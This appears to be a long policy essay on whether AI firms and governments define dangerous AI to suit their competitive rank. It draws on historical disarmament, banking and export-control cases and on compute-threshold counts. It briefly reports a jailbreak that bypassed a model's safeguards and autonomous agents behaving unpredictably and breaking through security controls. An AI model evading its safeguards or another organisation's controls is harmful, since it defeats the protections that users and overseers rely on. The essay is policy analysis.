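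California and the EU later turned much of the voluntary practice into law, and by June 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for mandatory testing. This counts partly against the argument, because companies that cited the immaturity of the science only as a tactic would probably have kept doing so after the tests improved. A more modest version of the argument, that companies' voluntary work influences which harms a law covers, holds up better. One of the second draft's criteria for selecting a systemic risk was that providers, scientists or others had already shown how to assess it, which favors the harms that leading companies have chosen to study.

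Defenders of the narrow list can reply that researchers worried about these catastrophes long before companies had anything to gain. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines. *Both eyes open* (2023) cites work from 2018 and 2019 on the misuse of AI, which predates every law discussed here. This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the list to suit themselves. However, Amodei and Jack Clark, both then at OpenAI, co-wrote the best-known 2018 report on misuse with many others, so researchers and companies weren't entirely separate even then.

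The reply also doesn't explain why the companies chose this list over the other. Researchers also documented racial and gender bias in commercial facial recognition in 2018, so both lists have respectable origins. Altman's and Amodei's long-standing fears probably explain part of the choice, and the companies may have preferred this list because it burdens their products less.

The companies' list also doesn't quite match what researchers fear now. The 272 experts in the survey that Saeri and colleagues used expected some of the most severe harm by 2030 from dangerous capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks, which supports a focus on catastrophe. They gave similar weight to a race to deploy AI at the expense of safety and to the concentration of power in whoever controls the most advanced systems. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists either of these risks as a harm developers must test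 for. The companies may have left them out because it would be difficult to test a single model for either, but both risks come largely from the leading companies' own position.

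## Whether actors change their definitions when their position changes

Anthropic and Meta differ in capability rank, but also in their founders, products and customers, and any of these could explain why they want different rules. Following one company over time removes much of this problem, because a company can lose a lead within months, while its founders' beliefs and business model usually last for years. If it asks for a different definition soon after its rank changes, rank becomes a more plausible cause.

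In the model proposed earlier for consultation data, subtracting a company's earlier request from its later one gives

change in log₁₀(requested threshold) = b × change in lag + change in setting

as long as its product and beliefs have stayed the same. Changes in setting, such as a new administration, remain in the equation, but they affect every company that deals with the same government. An observer can therefore subtract the change in a second company whose rank stayed constant. Suppose a company falls from the front to a year behind and asks for a threshold ten times higher than before, while a company that stayed at the front only doubles its request. The new setting then accounts for a factor of two and the fall in rank for a factor of five.

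The evidence is thin. Of the four companies considered here, only Anthropic has proposed its own compute threshold. For OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, the evidence shows only whether the company wanted the law to cover more or fewer models, and how strictly it wanted them regulated.

### OpenAI's retreat and partial return

In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, no rival had a comparable model. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested licensing or registration for models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities", with internal and external testing before release. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he told the senators he would accept a compute threshold but preferred one based on capabilities. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on which capabilities worried him, he was reluctant to say.

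Six days later Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They proposed an international authority that could inspect and restrict any project above a threshold of capability or compute, and wanted no licenses or audits below it. They compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies, so their threshold was presumably above GPT-4. OpenAI's rivals would have been even further below it, so the proposal wouldn't have burdened them at the time. It might have protected OpenAI later, if the authority had built its rules around the first company to need a license.

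By March 2025 Google and Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI, or nearly so, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a strong open-weight model. Lehane (2025), writing to the White House on OpenAI's behalf, now proposed that companies work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Participants would get protection from liability and from state rules on frontier models, such as SB 1047. He didn't define a class of dangerous models, because companies of any size could volunteer. His examples of risks were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and foreign espionage, whereas in 2023 OpenAI had wanted the international authority it proposed to concentrate on existential risk.

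Two months later Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. giga.law's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* pointed out that a licensing agency had been his "number one" recommendation in 2023.

This appears to support the competitive-interest view, since OpenAI asked for licenses when it was alone in the lead and dropped the idea once others had caught up. Lehane's letter also suggests a reason. He wrote that America's lead over China was narrowing, and that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. If OpenAI had come to see DeepSeek as its most dangerous competitor, strict American rules would have helped it less, because rules that can't be enforced against a rival don't raise that rival's costs.

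Google was gaining on OpenAI during the same two years, and in the same consultation it asked the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", according to TechTarget. The two companies therefore made much the same request, even though Google's rank was rising while OpenAI's lead was shrinking. Just Security lists preemption among the themes on which submissions from many kinds of organization converged. However, Google had never wanted a licensing agency, so OpenAI had to change its policy more to arrive at this request, and its loss of rank could explain some of that additional change.

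The new administration is a simpler explanation for most of this change. Lehane told Axios (2025) that OpenAI's policy work was "intersecting with where the administration is going". Altman's 2025 hearing was about beating China, and Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. In Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the policy analyst Peter Wildeford guesses that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". Lehane also pointed to a change in belief, saying that companies like OpenAI had become "pretty comfortable" with releasing models responsibly.

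Political setting may be only part of the explanation, because Anthropic and OpenAI made somewhat different requests to the same office in the same month. Anthropic asked the government to build up its own capacity to test models for national security risks, while OpenAI tied such testing to relief from state laws. Companies may therefore differ in how much they adjust their requests to suit the government in power.

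OpenAI changed direction again in June 2026, when it proposed mandatory federal testing of the most capable models, though without a power to block them. Its blueprint also opposed "blanket safe harbors" for developers, a departure from its 2025 position on liability. It now named loss of control as a risk. In September the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this OpenAI's first endorsement of a federal mandate for outside assessment.

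VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that by November OpenAI was preparing to campaign for "speed limits" on the most powerful systems. The 2023 essay had raised a similar idea, an agreed limit on how much frontier capabilities could grow each year. Lehane hadn't yet explained what the new limits would be, so the two proposals may have little in common.

OpenAI hadn't regained its sole lead by June 2026. If anything, Anthropic had moved ahead of it in April with Mythos. Losing that lead could therefore help explain why OpenAI stopped asking for mandatory rules in 2025, but not why it started asking again.

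Three other explanations are available for the return:

- **A more capable model.** Altman called OpenAI's new model, Astra, "a significant step forward" in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He added that working closely with government safety institutes would matter more as capabilities grew.
- **Misbehaving agents.** The News International's *OpenAI calls for binding national AI safety framework* (2026) linked the company's September appeal to unpredictable behavior by autonomous agents. That month Lehane also wanted developers to notify any organization whose security controls their models had broken through.
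- **The midterm elections.** VandeHei and Allen expected Democrats to win the House and be harsher on AI companies, and reported that Lehane's team had been stockpiling proposals since August.

The dates are some evidence against all three explanations of the June blueprint. Altman gave his interview about Astra in September, the appeal about agents came the same month, and the stockpiling began in August. OpenAI may have had early versions of Astra by June, and the elections were foreseeable. But the White House issued its own order on frontier models in the same week as the blueprint, so asking for federal testing no longer meant opposing the administration.

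Capability also can't explain the whole sequence by itself, because models improved throughout these three years while OpenAI's requests became weaker and then stronger again. The political setting changed direction twice, which makes it the best single explanation, even if the new models explain some of the urgency in September.

OpenAI changed its view of which models are dangerous much less than its view of how strong the rules should be. In November 2025, between its two changes of direction, it wrote that AI at roughly existing levels of capability should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens", but that superintelligence might need more. It had made nearly the same distinction in 2023.

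It is also debatable whether OpenAI was the same actor throughout. Sutskever left in 2024. Brockman is still its president, but he gives money to a political fund that calls for Congress to override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasts the fund's position with Lehane's praise for building national rules through the states. A study based only on OpenAI's official proposals would miss its president's political spending.

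### Anthropic's change without a change in rank

Anthropic was already among the leading AI developers in the summer of 2024, when its Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat OpenAI's best public model on many benchmarks. In its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, it objected mainly to how California would enforce the bill, especially to penalties before any harm had occurred, and not to which models the bill covered. Two years later it proposed that an agency might block a model before release, which is clearly enforcement before harm.

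Anthropic changed its request even though its capability rank had changed little in the meantime. Transparency was most of what it had asked for in 2025, but its *Policy* page calls transparency alone insufficient against the most serious risks. The page also says that the company "builds the world's most capable AI systems", but that is the company's description of itself, and at most it means that Anthropic moved from near the front to the front.

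Anthropic also changed its definition of a covered developer. Its July 2025 transparency proposal suggested cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. That December, Anthropic restated its aim as covering only "established frontier developers building the most capable models". Its June 2026 framework kept the $1 billion cutoff for research but raised the revenue cutoff to $500 million and counted only revenue from AI. It also set the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold Anthropic had accepted in SB 53.

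The lower compute threshold covers more models, but the higher revenue threshold exempts more companies. A developer with $300 million in AI revenue and a modest research budget would have met the financial test suggested in 2025 but not the one proposed in 2026. If Anthropic had wanted to use its stronger position against companies trailing it, it would have had no reason to exempt that developer. The new revenue figure may come from California's law, which had adopted $500 million in the meantime.

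Mythos makes it especially hard to tell why Anthropic's requests became stricter. The model improved Anthropic's rank and, according to Amodei, convinced him that voluntary transparency was no longer enough. Because both happened at about the same time, even a perfect correlation between Anthropic's rank and its requests wouldn't show whether the company was responding to its lead or to what the model could do.

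### Meta and Mistral

Meta's AI models were close to the most capable in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1 405B. That month Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives. Meta then fell further behind, particularly after many developers found Llama 4 disappointing in April 2025. That July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and in April 2026 the company released a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights.

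Meta therefore changed course in its products, but there is little sign of the change in what it asks of governments. It signed the July 2026 letter asking Washington not to restrict open weights prematurely, whereas it should have become readier to describe them as dangerous if a company's definition of risk followed its product. Signing committed Meta to little, though, and Meta still had a product to protect because it had said it hoped to publish the weights of later models. Zuckerberg's caution wasn't entirely new either. He had said in an April 2024 interview that Meta would stop releasing weights if a model's abilities changed so much that releasing them became irresponsible.

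Mistral has been behind the leaders for its whole existence, so it can't show what happens when a company gains or loses a lead. But its models grew, and the competitive-interest view predicts that a follower will ask for a higher threshold as its own models approach the existing one. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters. By the usual formula, it would have crossed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP if Mistral trained it on more than

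10^25 / (6 × 1.23 × 10^11) ≈ 1.36 × 10^13 tokens

or 13.6 trillion. Mistral hasn't published the number, but Meta used more than that for Llama 3.1, so it is quite possible that Mistral's model was over the line.

In 2023 Mensch wanted regulators to concentrate on the most powerful models, but by July 2025 he was asking the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act. A postponement would have helped OpenAI and Google as well as Mistral, whereas a slightly higher threshold would have exempted Mistral but not them. Mistral's change of emphasis fits a company that expects to be regulated soon, but a company thinking mainly about its rivals would have asked for the higher threshold. In 2026 Mistral signed the open-weights letter, which is consistent with its business at every stage.

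### How much four companies can show

| Company and period | Rank | Change in what it asked for | Other events that could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | From sole leader to one of several at the front | From licenses above a capability threshold to voluntary testing | New administration; competition from DeepSeek; departures of senior staff |
| OpenAI, 2025 to 2026 | One of several at the front throughout | Back to mandatory rules for the most capable models, without a power to block | White House order; midterm elections; Astra; misbehaving agents |
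| Anthropic, 2024 to 2026 | From near the front to the front | From opposing enforcement before harm to proposing it; lower compute threshold, higher revenue figure | Mythos; the passage of state laws |
| Meta, 2024 to 2026 | From close behind to further behind | No clear change | It stopped publishing the weights of its newest model |
| Mistral, 2023 to 2026 | Behind throughout | From rules for the most powerful models to a delay for everyone | Larger models of its own; the Act's duties were about to begin |

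Rank clearly changed in only two of these five periods. In one, OpenAI's request moved in the predicted direction, and in the other, Meta's didn't noticeably move. Anthropic's request changed a great deal while its rank barely changed.

Even if all four companies had moved in the predicted direction, that would have been weak evidence. If each had an even chance of doing so for unrelated reasons, all four would do so about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The real chance of a coincidental match is higher because the companies aren't independent. A single change of administration affected at least three of them, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Four companies are enough to refute the claim that definitions always follow rank, but far too few to measure how often they do.

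Anthropic's behavior after OpenAI and Google had moved a year ahead of it and stayed there would be stronger evidence than all of these. Its models would still be above 10^25 FLOP and its revenue far above $500 million, so its own proposal would continue to bind it when it could less easily afford the cost. If it kept asking the same Congress for the same threshold and the same power to block releases, competitive interest would be a poor explanation for its original request. If it instead began arguing for a threshold just above its own largest model, without any new evidence about the danger, the charge that Sacks has made since 2025 would look much stronger.

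This would have to happen before Congress passed such a law. Afterwards, a company might defend the law only because it had already paid to comply with it, as American textile companies may have done with the cotton dust standard.

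## How leading and lagging states define dangerous technology

Governments compete over AI too, and they can act on a definition of danger in ways that companies can't. A government can forbid its own firms to sell a dangerous technology to a rival country, or press the rival to stop building or using it. Restricting sales needs nobody else's consent, but it costs the country's own firms money and achieves little if the rival can get the technology elsewhere. Limiting what a rival builds or uses requires the rival's agreement or some power over its companies.

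If competitive interest explains how states define dangerous technology, we would expect a leading state to restrict access to whatever it has and its rivals lack. In negotiations over conduct, we would expect each state to describe its rivals' strengths as dangerous and its own as harmless. Older disputes over weapons, banks and computers are useful tests of this explanation because their outcomes are known.

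### "Offensive" weapons in 1932

About 60 states met in Geneva in February 1932 for the World Disarmament Conference. In April they accepted a British suggestion to ban particular kinds of weapons as well as reduce total armaments. They asked commissions on land, naval and air forces to identify the weapons that were most offensive, most effective against national defenses, or most threatening to civilians.

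| Weapon | Who called it offensive | Who defended it |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Britain and the United States, which had the largest surface fleets | France, Japan and several smaller navies, which relied on submarines to offset those fleets |
| Battleships | Germany, if they exceeded the 10,000 tons that the Treaty of Versailles allowed it | Britain and the United States |
| Aircraft carriers | Japan, which feared American carriers in the western Pacific | The United States |
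| Tanks | Germany, which the treaty forbade to have any | France, unless they weighed more than about 70 tons, roughly the weight of its own largest tank; Britain, if they were light |

Most of these delegations condemned the weapons that threatened them and defended the ones they relied on. Britain did both with bombers. In 1933 it proposed to ban aerial bombing except for "police purposes" in outlying regions, which is how it used bombers in its own empire. Winston Churchill had predicted this pattern in a 1928 fable about zoo animals that hold a disarmament conference. The rhinoceros wants to ban teeth but considers horns defensive, the lion and the tiger defend teeth and claws, and the bear wants to ban all of these and allow only hugging.

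Italy and Japan were exceptions because they proposed definitions that covered their own weapons. Italy offered to abolish both battleships and submarines, although it had a large submarine fleet, and Japan's definition included aircraft carriers, which it also had. Both countries may have expected to lose less than their rivals.

The commissions failed to agree partly because the question had no technical answer. A submarine can guard a harbor or blockade an island, and a gun that is defensive in a coastal fort is offensive at a border. The air commission also had to consider that a country could convert its airliners into bombers. The experts took instructions from their governments, so referring the dispute to them didn't remove the politics.

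Germany's legal position gave every answer more serious consequences. The German delegates argued that the victors had already defined offensive weapons in 1919 by listing what Germany couldn't have, and that every country should now give up the same weapons. If the conference had declared submarines defensive, Germany could have demanded some. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference never produced an agreed list.

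The record fits the competitive view well, but sincere fear would have led to nearly the same choices. Britain imported much of its food by sea, so submarines were among the weapons most dangerous to it. A delegate who honestly ranked weapons by the threat to his own country would have produced much the same list as one seeking an advantage over rivals.

### Bank capital in 1988

The Basel accord also limited conduct, and unlike the Geneva conference it succeeded. In July 1988 bank regulators from a dozen rich countries agreed that by the end of 1992 international banks should hold capital of at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital absorbs a bank's losses before depositors suffer. A bank that holds less capital can lend more cheaply. Japanese banks held little, and by 1988 they made up most of the world's ten largest banks.

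Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that the Basel Accord moved income from Japanese banks to American ones. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital, and the banks replied that they would lose business to foreign banks. Regulators could satisfy both Congress and the banks if foreign banks had to hold more capital too. In January 1987, American and British regulators announced a joint standard. They could apply it to any foreign bank that wanted to operate in New York or London, which gave Japan a strong reason to join.

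*Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (Kapstein 1989) offers the rival reading, that the regulators shared a problem. A large bank's failure could spread across borders, so each regulator wanted safer banks. But each also feared that acting alone would hurt its own country's banks, and a common standard removed that fear.

The accord's terms somewhat support Kapstein's account. Japan won the right to count 45% of its banks' unrealized gains on shares as capital, up to a cap. A bank that had paid ¥1 trillion for shares now worth ¥5 trillion could count ¥1.8 trillion of the ¥4 trillion gain. A standard meant mainly to hurt Japanese banks is unlikely to have included this. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, found that Japanese banks' shareholders gained nearly a third over the events that led to the accord, so investors evidently didn't expect it to cripple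 the banks.

Japanese share prices fell by more than half between the end of 1989 and 1992. If the shares in the example had halved in value, the countable gain would have dropped from ¥1.8 trillion to ¥0.675 trillion. Japanese banks did struggle to meet the standard, but the cause was a crash that the negotiators hadn't planned. Someone inferring the regulators' motives from who suffered would have reached a different conclusion in 1992 than in 1988.

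Oatley and Nabors are still persuasive about the threat, since an offer to cooperate on a shared problem doesn't usually need a threat behind it. Both accounts can be partly true, because American regulators wanted safer banks but didn't want their own banks to lose business as a result. Those banks were losing ground to Japanese banks, which makes this the best older example of a lagging country using a risk definition to constrain the leaders.

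### Supercomputers

For decades, the United States was clearly ahead in computing, and it used export controls to restrict access to its computers. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of speed, unlike the FLOP totals in AI law. They raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, and from 1996 they sorted countries into tiers. Buyers in one tier of about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, needed a license for any machine above a set limit.

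| Date announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995, in force 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in about six years, and American manufacturers pressed for each increase. Computer companies that had supported Bill Clinton's 1992 campaign lobbied for the changes of 1994 and 1995. From 1999 they worked through the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, whose members included Apple, Dell, IBM and Intel. That year, Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as a desktop computer that the government classed as a weapon.

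The manufacturers argued, with good reason, that foreign companies could build ordinary servers from the same processors, and that a buyer could link several small machines to match a large one. A Stanford study for the government had concluded by 1995 that officials couldn't effectively control machines of several thousand MTOPS. Members of Congress who worried about Chinese and Russian weapons programs opposed the manufacturers. In 1997 Congress passed a law that made the president wait 180 days before raising the limit, and it later cut the wait to 60 days. Congress's auditors complained repeatedly that the administration hadn't shown what the faster machines would let a foreign military do.

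Because the limit restricted foreign buyers, American companies lost sales. Washington wanted to keep capable machines from its rivals, while American manufacturers wanted to sell them before anyone else did. A leading state that restricts access therefore creates a domestic lobby for a narrower definition, made up of the firms that gave it the lead. A simple explanation based on competitive interest misses this conflict because it treats the state and its companies as one actor.

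### The diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration applied the same approach to AI with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* describes the rule as intended to help American companies lead in key foreign markets and to keep the most advanced technology from China. The rule sorted countries into three groups, with about 18 close allies and partners in the first, and limited how many advanced chips most other countries could buy.

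The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. The law firm King & Spalding explains that this control excluded all open-weight models and any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Few if any released models had reached that figure, so the control would mostly have applied to the next models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to Caixin Global (2025), a foreign developer that trained such a model on American chips would also have needed permission to send the weights to China.

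Officials exempted open models because they judged the economic and social benefits greater than the threat. The exemption is hard to justify if the danger lay in what a model could do, since Chinese engineers could download an open model as capable as a forbidden closed one. But a license requirement can't stop anyone from getting a published file, and the best open models at the time were less capable than the closed ones. The definition covered technology that the United States had, China lacked and officials could still withhold, as the competitive view predicts for a leading state's access rules. Fear of how China's military would use the models could also explain this definition. Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) counted China hawks in Congress, who had demanded clear red lines, among the winners.

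Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025) reported that China's commerce ministry opposed the rule on the day of its release and said it would severely damage companies worldwide, including American ones. Nvidia, which had the most sales to lose, was just as hostile. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of friendly countries by placing them in the middle group. Restrictions on chip sales to China continued under other rules, but the 10^26 control on weights never took practical effect.

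### The order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the same administration imposed a much stricter control on weights and access, without a threshold. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep every foreign national from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

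According to Harvard Law Review, the department's letter named the two products without placing them in a category on the government's export control list, so it didn't define a class of dangerous models. Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets it tell a company that particular exports need a license. Just Security notes that the department had often sent private letters of this kind to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters kept American products from a rival, while this one also kept a product from the citizens of allied countries.

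The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. According to MLex (2026), Anthropic later said the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Nationality is a poor proxy for that risk, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. Anthropic also argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. If that is right, the order restricted Anthropic's models but not others that posed a similar danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the government published no evidence to the contrary.

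Competitive interest explains part of what followed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that officials first restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Those organizations could look for flaws in their software while foreign ones waited. But the order also cut off American customers, which hurt the country's own leading laboratory, and a government interested only in commercial advantage would have wanted Anthropic to sell abroad.

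A political quarrel could also explain it. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Amodei had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so its worries weren't only about a company it disliked. OpenAI may have received a request rather than an order because of the quarrel, or just because Fable was already on the market.

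The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic committed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Some European legislators called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

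*Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), from China's Fudan University, makes much the same charge against Anthropic as Sacks does. Its better point is that Anthropic lost access to its own customers even though it had aligned itself with American strategy towards China. A company that asks its government to treat AI as a strategic weapon can't count on deciding who may use it.

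### China's draft controls

China's commerce ministry published draft export controls of its own on 16 October 2026, 21 months after it condemned the diffusion rule. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue the ministry has revised since 2001. It would ban some exports, including systems that write and mutate malicious code, and require licenses for others. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) and the newsletter ChinaTalk both reported that exporters must already register transfers of the listed technologies in advance.

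The Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang gives the draft's tests for large models. According to its article, 荣 (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a model's core technology needs a license if it meets any one of these:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of computation
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- capabilities that rank in the world's top ten

The compute figure is the same as California's and the diffusion rule's, but the parameter test can cover a model far below it. Many Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters on each token. Suppose one has 2 trillion parameters in all, uses 50 billion at a time, and learns from 30 trillion tokens. Its training compute is

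6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

or less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but it would still need a license if officials count every parameter. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion, as Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, pointed out.

The ranking test makes capability position part of the definition. A model that falls to eleventh place would leave the class unless it met one of the other tests. In its published answers to reporters, the ministry has also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This approach makes more sense for protecting a lead than for preventing harm, because a model doesn't become safer when ten others overtake it.

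The draft's exemptions matter more than its thresholds. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, as well as access through apps, websites and programming interfaces. 荣 says this exempts the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten, is exempt for the same reason. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is still covered because its weights are private. A foreign bank could use ERNIE through an interface, but Baidu would need a license to install a copy on the bank's own servers. According to Xinhua's report on the draft, developers who want to publish new weights would get nearly automatic approval, as would companies deploying a model on their own cloud abroad.

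The draft therefore binds Chinese companies with closed models, and foreigners who want to buy Chinese AI technology outright. Meta, for example, agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents that had developed its product in China and then moved to Singapore. China blocked the purchase in April 2026, and 荣 says the case pushed the government towards clearer export controls.

The ministry says that it is following international practice and that the draft targets no particular country, a point that Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) repeats. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said more frankly that China used to depend on imported technology, now exports it as well, and needs to stop core technologies from flowing out. This is decent evidence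 that a country's position matters, since the same ministry had opposed American controls on models when China had less to withhold. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because any country may object to a rival's export controls and still want its own.

The competitive view explains China's exemptions less well. Chinese developers lead the world in open-weight models, so a government that wanted to keep its strengths from rivals would have restricted those first. The draft barely restricts them, probably because free models win foreign users for Chinese companies. Industry had reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would make it harder to compete abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. American computer makers made much the same complaint in the 1990s.

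### Limits on what rivals build

The June order and the Chinese draft restrict access but don't call for developers in other countries to stop building anything. They therefore can't show whether states would define their rivals' AI as dangerous, as the delegates in Geneva did with weapons. American and Chinese officials have discussed conduct but haven't defined a dangerous model. AsiaOne reports that the two countries set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, and agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear-weapons decisions, a commitment that binds both equally.

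Lagging governments have had one clear chance to write a definition that bound the leaders. The EU can regulate any company that wants to sell in Europe, much as American and British regulators could set terms for banks operating in New York and London. But in 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked to exempt every company. The American banking regulators of 1987 acted more as the competitive view predicts, perhaps because their own banks could meet the standard they proposed.

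A negotiation between the United States and China over which models to limit would better test whether competitive interest shapes how states define dangerous technology. If it does, the United States would propose limiting powerful open-weight models, which China publishes more of, and China would propose limiting closed models with strong hacking abilities. The Chinese government already worries about Anthropic's Mythos, but Chinese companies are trying to build their own versions, so its position could change once they succeed.

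## Whom each kind of threshold catches and what it costs them

A company can use a threshold to hurt its rivals only if the threshold covers them and complying costs them enough to change what they do. That depends on how many companies are above the threshold and how much its duties cost.

### Models above each threshold

Most of the counts come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that estimates how much compute developers use to train their models.

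| Threshold | Early count | Mid-2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 81, and up to 86 more (April 2024) | At least 324 | None |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2 (December 2023) | 33, and up to 22 more | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 (December 2023) | 1, and possibly a few more | About 30 by the start of 2027 |

In December 2023, while the EU was settling its rules, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) counted two developers with models above 10^25 FLOP, OpenAI and the start-up Inflection, though Inflection was still unconfirmed. By mid-2025 Epoch AI could name 33 such models from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had trained 19 of them, and nine other companies, including Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco, had trained the other 14. In about 18 months, the threshold had gone from covering almost no one but OpenAI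 to covering more following companies than leading ones.

This happens to any fixed threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it grows tenfold in

log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.43 years

or about 17 months. A company that always trains with a tenth of the leaders' compute will therefore cross a threshold about 17 months after they do. Mistral probably crossed much sooner. The EU's draft of December 2023 had spared it, but Epoch's rough estimate for Mistral Large, released the following February, is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

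xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch confidently placed above the 10^26 FLOP threshold. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found models above 10^23 FLOP from 18 countries, and the number of confirmed models had roughly quadrupled a year later. Far fewer seem to be subject to the EU's duties so far. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab found 39 of the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires and thought another 20 were overdue (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Summaries for some older models aren't due until 2027.

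Forecasts of how many companies the rules would cover have been fairly accurate. The European Commission expected the systemic-risk tier to cover five to fifteen providers worldwide, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Epoch's count of 12 developers falls within that range, though some may not offer their models in Europe.

Forecasts of the number of models are harder to check because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicted about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. The largest training run Epoch can identify is still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. The lower figure implies growth of less than 40%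 a year from mid-2025. That looks too slow, because Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months.

### Compute

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, so it knows early whether a rule will apply. Outsiders have much more trouble working out the figure. Regulators rely on what developers report, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Compute can also be estimated from a model's test scores, but only roughly. When Epoch tried its method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

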